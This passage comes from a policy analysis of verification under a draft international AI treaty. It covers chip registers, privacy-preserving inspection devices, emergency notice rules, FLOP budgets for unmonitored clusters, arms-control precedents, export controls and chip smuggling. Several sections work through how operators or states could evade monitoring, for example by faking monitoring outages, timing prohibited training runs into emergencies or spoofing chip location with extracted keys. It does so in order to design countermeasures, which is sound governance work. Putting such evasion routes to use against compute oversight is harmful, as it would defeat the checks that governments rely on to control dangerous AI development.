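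Under the MIRI draft, a military data centre is still a covered cluster, so its chips have to appear in the register. Article VII(5) changes only how inspectors check them. A government that transferred a commercial site to its army would gain privacy but not a larger allowance. Negotiators should resist any request to leave military chips out of the count. They should also set a baseline date before the signing, so that chips moved in the preceding months are still counted.

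The other signatories knew enough to object because they could compare the declared figures with their own intelligence, and tanks are large enough for satellites to spot. Satellites would not detect an army taking control of 2,000 chips in an existing building. A treaty should therefore require notice whenever a site becomes sensitive, and full access immediately before the change, so that inspectors have a reliable count of the chips there before their access is limited.

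### Checking without learning secrets

Daley argues in War on the Rocks, a security policy magazine, that each additional degree of assurance may expose strategically valuable information, while trying to protect that information leaves more uncertainty. Daley's example is an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare all training runs above a certain size in advance. To verify that a run stayed within its declaration, an inspector might ask about the number of chips, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The answers could also show how fast the inspected country can mobilise compute, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities do secret work.

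The argument builds on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use this conflict between transparency and security to explain why arms control is rare. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the conflict is worst when permitted and forbidden activities look alike and take place in the same building. Missile silos are easy to recognise and separate from civilian activity, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places AI data centres between these two cases, because they are large and easy to spot from outside but mix commercial, scientific and military work inside.

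Daley thinks better technology can make the problem worse. Software that detects a forbidden run in a stream of data may also reveal a laboratory's schedule, and a rival can store reports that are harmless today and extract more from them once its software improves. Politicians who oppose the agreement can also cite any remaining uncertainty to demand more intrusion. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Later that year they signed a treaty that did not ban underground tests, the kind that most needed inspection.

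Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention partly addresses the problem of inspecting sensitive sites. A state facing a challenge inspection may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit inspectors to rooms they choose at random. It may also restrict sample analysis to testing for the presence of listed chemicals. If it limits access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way, so the burden of proof stays with that state.

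The MIRI draft similarly protects training data. Inspectors examine it under supervision, with a record of what they saw, and may not remove any storage devices. Daley wants to go further and design for "filterability", so that the inspected side can verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on their promise to ignore unrelated information.

Automated checks can limit the information that leaves a sensitive site. Between 1996 and 2002, American, Russian and IAEA specialists worked on instruments that would measure a sealed container of weapons plutonium and display only whether it met agreed criteria. A device at a sensitive data centre could likewise analyse the electric current, network traffic and log internally and report only whether it had found forbidden training. Cryptography might allow similarly limited checks on some inference. FlashProve comes with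 a formal proof that its protocol reveals nothing else about the private data, according to Help Net Security, and a single setup of about 39 minutes covers some 16 million requests to a model.

Even a yes-or-no report can reveal the inspected state's computing schedule if the device sends it whenever a job ends. The device could instead report at fixed times, regardless of what the chips are doing, and send only alarms outside that schedule. The state would then reveal little more than its compliance, and the alarms would mean that inspectors don't have to wait a month to learn of a prohibited run that takes three days.

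But both sides have to trust the device. The inspected state will fear that it hides a transmitter, and the inspectors will fear that it reports compliance no matter what. The plutonium instruments raised the same two fears, and the parties never put them into routine use. A practical remedy is to build many identical devices, let each side take some apart, and choose at random which ones to install. Daley regards it as conjecture that any filter could withstand a hostile state, and so far nobody has evidence that one could.

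METR's recent study of Anthropic raised a similar problem on a smaller scale. METR's staff had extensive access, but Anthropic heavily redacted the public report, and *Iron Makes Iron* says that this contributed to doubts about the study's rigour. A treaty between two powers would be slightly easier, because each government needs to convince the other's inspectors and can give the public only a summary. Those inspectors would still have to persuade their own legislature that a sealed device's report of compliance justifies giving up a lead in AI.

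## Emergency operations and late notice

An operator has only hours to respond to an emergency, whereas negotiators can spend years on an exemption for submarines or hospitals before anyone uses it. If water is entering the machine hall or the monitoring system has failed, the operator has to act before inspectors can approve anything. A treaty therefore has to settle in advance what the operator may do and how inspectors will check it later.

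An operator may need to move chips, start a training run, or keep working while the monitors are down. One rule can't cover all three, because they leave different evidence. Inspectors can still count moved chips a week later. A finished training run leaves a model that staff can copy in minutes, and nobody can prove afterwards that every copy is gone. Work done while the monitors were down may leave no evidence at all.

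### When work cannot wait

Suppose forecasters warn that a river will flood a data centre's lower hall the next day, and the operator wants to move forty racks out of it. With four eight-chip servers to a rack, that is 1,280 H100s. The MIRI draft normally requires notice two weeks before chips move, so the operator can't give the usual notice and still move them before the flood.

After a fire or a power cut, an operator is more likely to move work than hardware, because it can restart a hospital's software at another site in minutes. If the other site is declared and its monitors are running, this needs almost no special permission. Inspectors see the chips start up, and the operator adds a line to the log. The move is harder to accommodate if the treaty requires advance notice of every new workload, or if the only spare chips are at a site inspectors don't visit.

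Urgent training is harder to accommodate. A health ministry might want to retrain a protein model on a new virus, or security engineers might want to train a model to recognise a piece of malware while it is still spreading. Under the MIRI draft, they could start most such jobs at once, because the jobs would stay below the 10²² FLOP at which approval is required. A thousand H100s would reach that threshold in seven hours. An emergency exception would matter only for larger runs, which the treaty is meant to supervise or prevent.

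Monitoring can also fail while everything else works. For example, intruders might get into the network that carries camera pictures and current readings to the inspectors, and technicians might disconnect it to keep them out. The chips are undamaged and customers notice nothing, so the operator has no commercial reason to stop. This is also the easiest emergency to fake, because nobody has to damage any chips.

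### Emergency powers in the MIRI draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues covers emergency transfers in one sentence of Article V(6). When chips move for "safety or security reasons", the technical body and the Executive Council must receive notice "as soon as practicable". The technical body then verifies that the transfer happened as reported.

The draft's requirement to give notice "as soon as practicable" could mean within an hour or, for an operator whose offices have burnt down, within two weeks. The draft doesn't specify who declares the emergency or who sends the notice, so an operator and its government could each wait for the other to act. It doesn't require anyone to keep evidence of the cause. Covered clusters must still be in declared facilities, but in a flood the only dry building available may be an undeclared warehouse. It is also unclear whether relocated chips may run before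 inspectors arrive.

The later check is also narrow. Inspectors who confirm that 1,280 chips moved from one town to another have verified the reported transfer, but not whether the river rose or how the chips were used before the visit.

The words "security reasons" in the exception may cause more trouble than "safety". Scher and colleagues want chips concentrated in a few places partly so that other governments can watch them and, as a last resort, disable them. A government that fears such an attack has a security reason to scatter its chips, just when other governments most need to know where they are. Negotiators could limit the exception to fire, flood and similar physical dangers, though a government that expected a war would probably ignore the limit.

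The draft's other emergency power is the Director-General's thirty-day right to change the limits on training runs and clusters, and the boundaries of restricted research, without waiting for the Council. It applies when delay would pose a security risk. This makes sense if, for example, someone publishes an algorithm that makes small training runs dangerous.

But the draft doesn't specify whether the change can loosen the limits or only tighten them. A Director-General who thought a defensive model was urgently needed could raise the training limit. In thirty days, 10,000 H100s could then do ten times the training normally allowed, finishing the model before the old limit returned. The draft also doesn't specify whether a Council member's veto takes effect within the thirty days, and it doesn't prevent the Director-General from reissuing the same change on day thirty-one. It would be safer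 if the Director-General could use this power only to tighten the limits, and only the Council could loosen them.

Under the draft, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve even an urgent training run in writing before it starts. The draft has no specific rule for monitoring failures, only the general rule that chips must be off if the technical body decides it can't verify their use. An operator could presumably keep the chips running until the body decides.

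### How much training fits into three days

Three days sounds like a reasonable time in which to report a disaster. For 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, it contains 259,200 seconds of work:

10,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 259,200 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is the draft's limit for a new model, so a notice that arrives after 72 hours could arrive after a prohibited run has finished. The same chips would pass the limit for further training of an existing model in seven hours. If they use 8-bit numbers at 50 per cent utilisation, as Scher and colleagues assume, the two times fall to 28 hours and less than three hours.

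An operator surprised by a real flood would struggle to use the time for a large run, because large runs need prepared data and tested code, and they often crash. An operator that had planned the gap would have the data and code ready, so inspectors should check afterwards for large data transfers and small test runs in the days before the emergency. Such an operator could also spread the run over several emergencies.

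Rearranging the formula gives the number of chips that could safely run without monitoring:

chips = FLOP limit ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × seconds)

| Time without monitoring | H100s needed to reach 10²² FLOP | H100s needed to reach 10²³ FLOP | H100s needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1,170 | 11,700 | 117,000 |
| 24 hours | 290 | 2,900 | 29,000 |
| 72 hours | 98 | 980 | 9,800 |

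If the operator might use 8-bit numbers at 50 per cent utilisation, all these figures must be divided by 2.5. The 10²² FLOP column is the best basis for a cap because anyone may do that much training without approval. An operator that stays below the cap therefore can't use a single emergency to do training that it couldn't have done on an ordinary day.

### Surprise exercises under the Vienna Document

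Armies have a good reason to give late notice when they test whether troops can respond at a few hours' warning, because announcing the test six weeks ahead would defeat its purpose. The Vienna Document, a military transparency agreement among the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), allows late notice for such tests.

The document normally requires 42 days' notice of an exercise with at least 9,000 troops, and states must invite foreign observers if there are 13,000 or more. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, explains that if the troops themselves have had no warning, the state may give notice as the exercise begins. It then has to invite observers only if the exercise lasts more than 72 hours.

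The earlier Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was vaguer. It called for 21 days' notice of major manoeuvres or, for those arranged at shorter notice, a message at the earliest possible opportunity before the start. "When the troops begin" improves on this by setting a definite moment. The MIRI draft's "as soon as practicable" is similarly vague to the Helsinki wording, and doesn't even require notice before the activity starts.

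Russia made heavy use of the exception. According to NATO (2017), it added no-notice "snap" exercises to its annual programme after a 2013 decree by Vladimir Putin, and some were larger than most of its big planned exercises. Hill Post reported that an early one in the Black Sea involved up to 7,000 personnel, and that a Russian official pointed out that notice was required only from 9,000. Later exercises were far above that threshold. NATO's deputy secretary general, Alexander Vershbow, counted about a dozen large unannounced drills in two years and said that a loophole allowed them (Associated Press, *NATO*, 2016).

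His superior, Jens Stoltenberg, told reporters that snap exercises were a way of not following the document's notice rules, according to International Business Times. Russia's defence ministry replied that NATO was using a supposed Russian threat to create panic.

Despite the quarrel, it is not clear whether any of this broke the rules. *Russian Snap Exercises in the High North*, a case study from NATO StratCom COE, describes a readiness exercise that was much larger than Russia first announced and coincided with a Norwegian exercise nearby. NATO believed such exercises violated the spirit of the document. Norway, which was much closer to the troops, treated the activity as routine and did not complain to the OSCE.

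They could disagree because the exception depends on what the troops knew beforehand. The general staff may have planned the exercise for months, so long as the units hadn't been told, and outsiders can't check when planning began or what the units knew. The exception also doesn't limit the number of troops or how often a state may use it.

The danger went beyond a loss of information. The European Council on Foreign Relations paper *Rehearsals for war* argues that an exercise can prepare for a military operation and provide cover for its opening stage, when early notice and foreign observers would get in the way. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Russia consistently under-reported troop numbers to avoid observation.

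The document also lets a state worried by unusual military activity demand an explanation, which the other side must give within 48 hours, according to Russia Matters' *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*. This right is useful, but an AI treaty would need a faster answer, because 10,000 H100s can do about 7 × 10²³ FLOP in 48 hours.

Better drafting of the Vienna Document might not have been enough. PIR Center (2022), a Russian think tank, suggested that Russia could make its snap checks more transparent without changing the document, so the wording can't have been the only obstacle. Hybrid CoE (2023), a European centre that studies hybrid threats, has a case study on Russia's failure to apply the document before invading Ukraine in February 2022. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (2023) reports that Russia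 then refused to take part in the 2023 exchange of military data and accused 29 other states of sending notifications late. A rule on late notice won't restrain a state that no longer cares about looking compliant, though it can expose one that still does.

### Five milligrams of saxitoxin

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a much narrower exception. Both governments must normally give 30 days' notice before a Schedule 1 chemical crosses a border. One of these chemicals is saxitoxin, a nerve poison that some algae produce and that builds up in shellfish. The US Army once developed it as a weapon, but food laboratories also need tiny amounts to calibrate the test for whether shellfish are safe to eat.

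Nobody can predict when poisonous algae will bloom, so a laboratory may suddenly need more of the saxitoxin standard. Suppliers could deliver it within days before the convention, but delivery could take six or eight weeks under the new rules, according to *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998), a report from the OPCW, which carries out the convention. Thirteen scientists at the seminar signed a statement saying that the notice period put lives at risk and that transfers of less than five milligrams would meet urgent needs.

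The parties followed that advice almost exactly. Under paragraph 5bis, printed in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, governments may give notice at the time of transfer for up to five milligrams of saxitoxin intended for medical or diagnostic use. They must still list every transfer in an annual declaration, with the quantity, recipient and purpose, and the recipient may not pass the chemical on to a third country. American importers must notify their own government of these transfers three days ahead, compared with 45 days for other Schedule 1 chemicals, according to Chanrobles' *15 C.F.R. Part 712*.

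Five milligrams of saxitoxin can be fatal. The OPCW's *Saxitoxin Fact Sheet* (2014) reports deaths after people swallowed between 0.5 and 12.4 milligrams. But a state that wanted even one gram would need 200 shipments of the maximum size, each with its own notice and an entry in the annual declaration. The exception is safe because the amount allowed is small compared with what a weapons programme would need, and because repeated use is visible.

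The five-milligram allowance also closely matches its purpose. One supplier shipped the standard in units of 360 micrograms, so five milligrams covers about fourteen of them. An AI treaty could similarly size an emergency allowance to, for example, a hospital's diagnostic service rather than the whole data centre that hosts it.

### Special reports to the IAEA

Nuclear safeguards offer the best model for handling a monitoring failure. Under INFCIRC/153, a state must send the IAEA a special report without delay if an unusual incident suggests that it may have lost more nuclear material than an agreed limit. It must do the same if containment has changed unexpectedly in a way that could have allowed someone to remove material. The IAEA may then carry out a special inspection to verify the report.

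In the United States, companies whose plants are under these safeguards must telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission immediately in either case, as FindLaw's *§ 10.75.36 Special reports* sets out.

The duty to report a change in containment is the part worth copying. A hole in the wall triggers it, even if nothing is missing and no matter who made the hole. An AI treaty could likewise require a report as soon as a failure makes unmonitored training possible. The operator wouldn't have to admit wrongdoing, and inspectors could act before establishing who had attacked the network.

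### A rule for each emergency

All three precedents require notice at or close to the time of the event. An operator moving chips out of a flood could telephone before the first lorry leaves, giving the cause, the number of chips and the destination. If the operator is busy evacuating people, it could still meet a fixed two-hour deadline, provided a national authority can make the call on its behalf. Serial numbers and photographs could follow within a day.

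The chips do no computing on the lorry, so the risk begins when somebody plugs them in. The moved racks should therefore stay off until inspectors have counted them. Inspectors stationed at the old site could travel with the racks. If none do, an inspection within two days is realistic, because the MIRI draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any covered cluster within 12 hours of an international airport. If the 1,280 chips from the flooded hall ran unwatched for three days, they could do 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, enough for a forbidden modification of an existing model.

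The treaty should not allow late notice for training runs, because inspectors can reverse an unnecessary transfer but can't undo what a developer gains by training a model. It can speed up approval instead. The two governments could agree beforehand on code for a few kinds of urgent work, such as adapting a named protein model to a new virus, so that inspectors would only have to review the new data. The treaty could also require inspectors to answer within 12 hours. European law instead lets authorities waive certain checks on AI systems in an emergency, but those checks aren't meant to stop anyone from training a forbidden model.

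Even under a fast-track procedure, either government could still veto the request, perhaps because it suspected that the defensive model would be good at attacking. Meanwhile, the developer could do up to 10²² FLOP without approval, which would often be enough to find out whether the idea works. A cluster of 10,000 H100s can do that much computation in 42 minutes.

If monitoring fails, the operator should report it immediately and cut back to the number of chips in the table, which is about 290 if inspectors are due within 24 hours. Inspectors would need a measurement from outside the broken system to check that the operator keeps to that limit, and electricity use is the obvious choice. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them use about 7 megawatts and 290 use about 0.2. A separate meter on the supply cable would show the difference even if every camera had failed.

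The operator should also store hashes and encrypted copies of its logs at another site as it writes them, so that if a fire destroys the machines, the record of what they were doing survives. The best evidence of what caused the emergency comes from outside organizations, such as the fire service, the power company or the river authority.

Permission to run unmonitored should expire automatically, say after 24 hours, unless inspectors renew it. Otherwise the operator has no reason to hurry the repairs. An inspection should follow every emergency, even if the operator reports that everything is back to normal, because a cheating operator has the most to gain just after the emergency, when everyone is eager to finish.

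Someone also has to count the emergencies at each site, because a series can reveal more than any single event, as Vershbow's dozen drills in two years did. If honest sites lose their monitors once a year on average, and the failures are independent, about nineteen in a thousand would have four or more failures in a year by chance. A high count should therefore lead to a closer inspection, not an accusation. The treaty should also require a running total of the FLOP used in emergencies. At 10²² FLOP per emergency, an operator would need ten emergencies to reach the limit for modifying an existing model and a hundred to reach the limit for a new one.

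### What the safeguards cost in a real emergency

Cutting a site from 10,000 chips to 290 means switching off 97 per cent of them. If H100s cost $31,000 each and last four years, leaving those chips idle for a day wastes about $200,000 in hardware, and losing customers could cost far more. Some customers may run services that people depend on, such as hospital or banking systems. Operators should therefore agree in advance which services get the permitted chips, so that an engineer on the night shift doesn't have to choose.

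A strict shutdown rule also makes the monitors a new target for attackers. Anyone who could disable them across a country could shut down most of its AI services without attacking any data centre's main systems. A rival government or a criminal gang seeking a ransom might be tempted to try.

Limiting the bandwidth between groups of 128 H100s would reduce this problem, provided that the limiters kept working when the monitoring network failed. Each group on its own could do only about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in three days. All 10,000 chips could then stay on inference for a day or two at much less risk, at least with today's training methods. Inspectors would need to test the limiters before relying on them during an attack.

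Honest operators may also hide emergencies if reporting one brings inspectors and a mark on their record. The MIRI draft makes this more likely because it presumes the worst intent behind any excess training. A treaty could promise no penalty for the emergency itself if the operator reported on time, stayed under the cap and kept its logs. Operators would then have a reason to report even embarrassing outages, since the violation would be failing to report them.

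Governments can reduce this burden by paying for faster inspections. The permitted number of chips is inversely proportional to the time they run unwatched, so an operator could keep 1,170 chips on if inspectors arrived in six hours, compared with 290 if they took 24. Permanent inspectors with portable meters could often arrive even sooner. A hospital waiting for its diagnostic software may depend more on whether inspectors are on duty at the data centre than on the treaty's wording.

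## Moving chips between sites and countries

Most chip transfers are routine. Operators sell old servers, return faulty ones to the maker and fill new data halls, and they usually know about these moves weeks ahead. A treaty can therefore be stricter about routine transfers than about emergency ones. It needs to be, because every move takes chips away from the seals and meters that inspectors rely on.

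### A shipment under the MIRI draft

Suppose an operator in Virginia sells forty racks, holding 1,280 H100s, to a data centre near Osaka, and both countries have joined the treaty. Under Article V(6) of the draft by Scher and colleagues, the American government must notify the technical body at least 14 days before the racks move, and the body must approve the transfer. Article VI gives sales between parties a presumption of approval, so the body would need a reason to refuse. Neither provision sets a deadline for the body's decision, so the racks may have to wait longer than 14 days.

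Inspectors may observe the move and visit transport hubs along the way. Both governments must coordinate with the body on the route, custody and receipt. In Virginia, inspectors could read the serial numbers as technicians load the racks, then seal the crates. The draft allows the body to demand custody records but doesn't make them compulsory. A good record would give the time of every handover, from the haulier to the airport warehouse to the airline, and the seal numbers each party saw. In Osaka, inspectors would compare the seals and serial numbers with the Virginia list before anyone switched the racks on.

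Article V(6) doesn't mention a receipt for moves within one country. It requires the body to verify that an emergency transfer happened as reported, but has no such requirement for routine transfers. A message from the receiving site within a day of arrival would provide the missing confirmation with little effort.

Governments have to update the register only every 90 days, so the register could still list the racks in Virginia almost three months after they reach Osaka. Inspectors would have to combine the latest register with every transfer approved since. The notice rule also covers "any planned transfer of AI chips", with no minimum size. Under a literal reading, a laboratory with a single H100, which it needn't register, would have to wait two weeks for permission to move it to the building next door.

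### New chips and broken ones

Under Article VI, the technical body would monitor each new AI chip from the making of its processor and high-bandwidth memory, through testing, packaging and assembly, until it is installed in a declared cluster. Any factory the body couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council could also cap annual production to prevent countries from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty.

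Chip sales to countries outside the treaty face a presumption of denial. The rules for chipmaking machines are stricter, and even a sale between two parties to the treaty needs the Council's consensus. Scher and colleagues explain that a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep making chips long after its owner withdraws from the treaty.

They think monitoring is feasible because so few companies are involved. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. China's growing domestic industry is a partial exception. If monitoring proved impossible, the fallback would be to stop making AI chips.

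If Article VI means that every new chip must go to a declared cluster, a university couldn't buy eight new H100s for its own laboratory, and the exempt stock would shrink as old chips fail. That would solve much of the problem with exempt clusters but hurt the people the exemption is meant to help. Under Article V, however, governments would monitor sales of loose chips, which suggests that the drafters expected such sales to continue. A final text would have to make clear whether exempt clusters can buy new chips.

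Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the body certifies that they have been destroyed. Nobody may destroy a chip without oversight or salvage parts from it without permission. Otherwise, an owner could claim that any missing chip had been scrapped, or build one working server from two broken ones.

The rule creates steady work. If 5 per cent of the chips at a site with 10,000 H100s failed each year, the operator would have about ten to dispose of every week. Inspectors could hardly attend every disposal, but the operator could lock the failed chips in a sealed cage and destroy them once a month in front of a witness. Returning a faulty chip to the maker for repair is also a transfer and needs 14 days' notice.

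### Missiles, reactor fuel and nerve agents

New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had the most developed system for tracking individual objects. Every missile and heavy bomber had its own identifier, which inspectors could check on site. The two governments exchanged full data every six months and notified each other of most changes within five days. They gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left its factory. By early 2023 they had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

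The treaty also required the host to stop moving the relevant missiles and launchers out of a base within an hour of inspectors naming it for inspection. Article V of the MIRI draft has no such freeze, but one would be easy to add because racks of servers take many hours to disconnect and load.

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. The treaty's tracking system had worked for years, but it depended on both the United States and Russia wanting to continue.

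Under the nuclear safeguards document INFCIRC/153, a state must normally notify the IAEA at least two weeks before it prepares to ship more than one effective kilogram, the weighted unit described earlier, of nuclear material to another country. Shipments to the same country within three months count together, so an exporter can't avoid notice by sending many small parcels. The same rule applied to chips would let a laboratory move its one H100 without notice but require notice from an owner who moved one every day.

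The IAEA can check and seal the material before it leaves but may not delay the shipment, whereas the MIRI draft requires approval. Under the nuclear agreement, the exporter is also responsible for the material until the importer takes over, which must happen by the time the material arrives. If a shipment is significantly late and the responsible state has reason to fear a loss, it must send a special report. The MIRI draft could adopt both rules almost word for word.

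Besides requiring the 30 days' notice described earlier, the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids anyone who receives a Schedule 1 chemical from another country to pass it on to a third country. A permanent ban like this would be too harsh for servers, which owners commonly resell, but recent smuggling suggests that resale is the main danger.

### American export licences

In the absence of a treaty, the United States comes closest to regulating transfers of AI chips worldwide. Exporters of controlled chips apply for a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which considers who is involved and whether the chips might end up in China. According to a compliance guide on Mondaq, a foreign data centre breaks American law if it knowingly buys chips that were exported without the necessary licence, even if they had already left the United States. Civil fines can reach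 twice the value of the transaction, and the worst offenders face up to 20 years in prison.

The Bureau of Industry and Security extended this system on 19 November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because buyers there might divert the chips. Recipients headquartered in the United States don't need a licence but must report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

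The rule also covers chips that Chinese companies rent without importing. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide these companies with more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the bit length of the numbers it processes. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), linked data centres count together. The MIRI draft rates an H100 at 15,824 units, so the limit is about 758 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, that many chips would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 39 days. The limit is far too high for enforcing the MIRI draft's training ban, though it may be acceptable to a government trying to slow its rivals.

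Some of the rule's other provisions would be useful in a treaty. If a data centre starts renting chips to a Chinese company above the limit, it needs a new licence even though the chips haven't moved. Katten also explains that if a data centre refuses to say who its customers are, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, so refusing doesn't help the data centre get its chips.

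Shipments already on their way when the rule appeared could continue under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Without such a clause, shippers who had followed the old rules would break the law while their chips were in transit. Anyone who learned of a new rule early could still rush chips out before it appeared, just as the Soviet Union moved tanks east before signing the CFE Treaty. The baseline date recommended earlier for an AI treaty should therefore also cover chips in transit.

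### What smugglers have moved

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation which found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China illicitly in three months. That sum would buy about 32,000 H100s at 2025 prices. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 at once. He said that a shell company usually imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, sends them on to China and then disappears.

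C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced $13.4 million of Nvidia chips through regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. It also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation there and in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company counted every chip it sold to Megaspeed.

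American prosecutors have charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Senator Mike Rounds's office counts at least eight Chinese networks with deals of more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

These figures aren't equally reliable. The shipments that C4ADS traced would amount to only about 430 H100s at the 2025 price. The purchases linked to Megaspeed are far larger, but they don't prove smuggling. Prosecutors still have to prove their charges, and Rounds was promoting a bill when his office gave its figure. Even so, the lowest figure is alarming for a treaty whose exempt cluster has 16 chips.

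In the method Grunewald described, the first delivery is legal, so a check at the border finds nothing wrong. Inspectors have to return after the sale, or hear from somebody who knows where the chips went. Under Rounds's bill, such informants would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines. If a $100 million deal led to the maximum civil fine of twice its value, an informant could earn $20–60 million. The Senate has passed the bill, but the House must also approve it.

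### The Chip Security Act

Congress is also considering a bill to require location verification on advanced chips. As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require it before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. By November, the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, but the administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

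On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the act in the final defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the bill, as it has done every year for half a century. The act would now require "location tracking or inventory monitoring". That wording seems to let a company rely on inventory checks instead of a signal from the chip, which may answer the industry's earlier complaint that tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible.

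### Locating a chip by signal delay

The best-known method measures how long a chip takes to answer. A trusted "landmark server" at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a signature made with its secret key. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of at most 150 kilometres between the server and the chip. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a chip's reply four milliseconds after sending a request, the chip must be within 600 kilometres and can't be in Guangzhou, about 2,500 kilometres away. The true distance is usually much shorter than the maximum, because signals in optical fibre travel at only two-thirds of the speed of light and cables rarely run straight.

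An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so a quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is near the server. A slow reply may mean only that the network is busy, so the server can repeat the test and use the fastest reply.

The method's precision depends mostly on delays unrelated to distance. If the chip and the network take an unknown extra two milliseconds to respond, the estimate is uncertain by up to 300 kilometres. That is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait, or a declared hall from a hidden one on the next street. Signal delay is therefore much more useful for an export control that depends only on which country a chip is in than for the MIRI draft, which requires knowing the building.

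The main weakness, according to Scher and Thiergart, is that someone who extracts a chip's secret key can have another device answer in its place from the permitted country. Transformer reports a successful demonstration with H100s, but a demonstration with a cooperative owner doesn't show that the key would stay secret if a government tried to extract it.

Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence location software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The software monitors more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia says it will also keep visiting customers to check that its products are still there. Tom's Hardware says that customers install the software themselves and that it estimates location partly from network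 delay.

A smuggler can switch such software off. The chip then stops reporting, but this is only weak evidence of smuggling, since chips also stop reporting when they break or are being moved. A government that received notice of every transfer and a certificate for every destroyed chip could rule out those explanations and investigate the other chips that had stopped reporting.

### Plan A and the surveillance objection

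Plan A is a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI together without having to trust each other. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* summarises its rules for chips. Chip factories, the companies that buy chips and the data centres that house them would all register with their government and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips, so the rules would also cover the step that smugglers exploit. Eventually the chips would run software that lets either government halt their work at any time.

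Critics called this an "Orwellian dystopia" and a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten, a blog by a psychiatrist, replies that the United States already regulates medicines such as Xanax and Adderall similarly. The factories that make them and the pharmacies that sell them register and accept inspections, and each sale to a patient is recorded in a database that doctors can read. The rules cause tiresome paperwork and sometimes severe shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and hardly anyone thinks the system has turned the country into a police state. There are far fewer chip factories than pharmacies, so regulating them should be easier.

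This is a convincing reply about registers and resales, because a register of H100s mostly contains company names, which are less private than a patient's prescription. The comparison with pharmacies is weaker for the halting software, because no pharmacy gives a foreign government the power to shut it down. Chip inspectors would also want to know what the chips are computing, which raises the secrecy problems discussed earlier.

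The objection could also become stronger with time. Plan A exempts phones and laptops because it estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10 per cent of the world's supply. If production of consumer devices were on course to double, Plan A would consider capping their number through tradable permits or redesigning their chips so that they couldn't train AI. At current growth rates, that would happen in the mid-2030s, though better algorithms could bring the date forward. Rules that at first covered a few hundred companies might then affect what everyone can buy.

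Controlled medicines are also a cautionary example, though the blog doesn't discuss this. American wholesalers reported their opioid deliveries to a federal database throughout the 2000s, but officials were slow to act on the records, and some small-town pharmacies received millions of pills before anyone stopped the shipments.

### Balancing a register of a million chips

To use its records, an inspectorate has to work out how many chips each site should have and compare the result with a count:

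expected stock = last register + new chips + arrivals − departures − certified destructions

Nuclear inspectors make a similar calculation for uranium and plutonium, but it never balances exactly because measurements of powders and liquids always contain some error. Chips can be counted one by one, so a wrong total means that either somebody has made a mistake or a chip is missing. Inspectors can identify a missing chip by its serial number.

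Suppose a treaty covers 1,000,000 H100s, of which 20,000 move each 90-day quarter and spend ten days in transit. The average number on the road at any time is:

20,000 ÷ 90 × 10 ≈ 2,200

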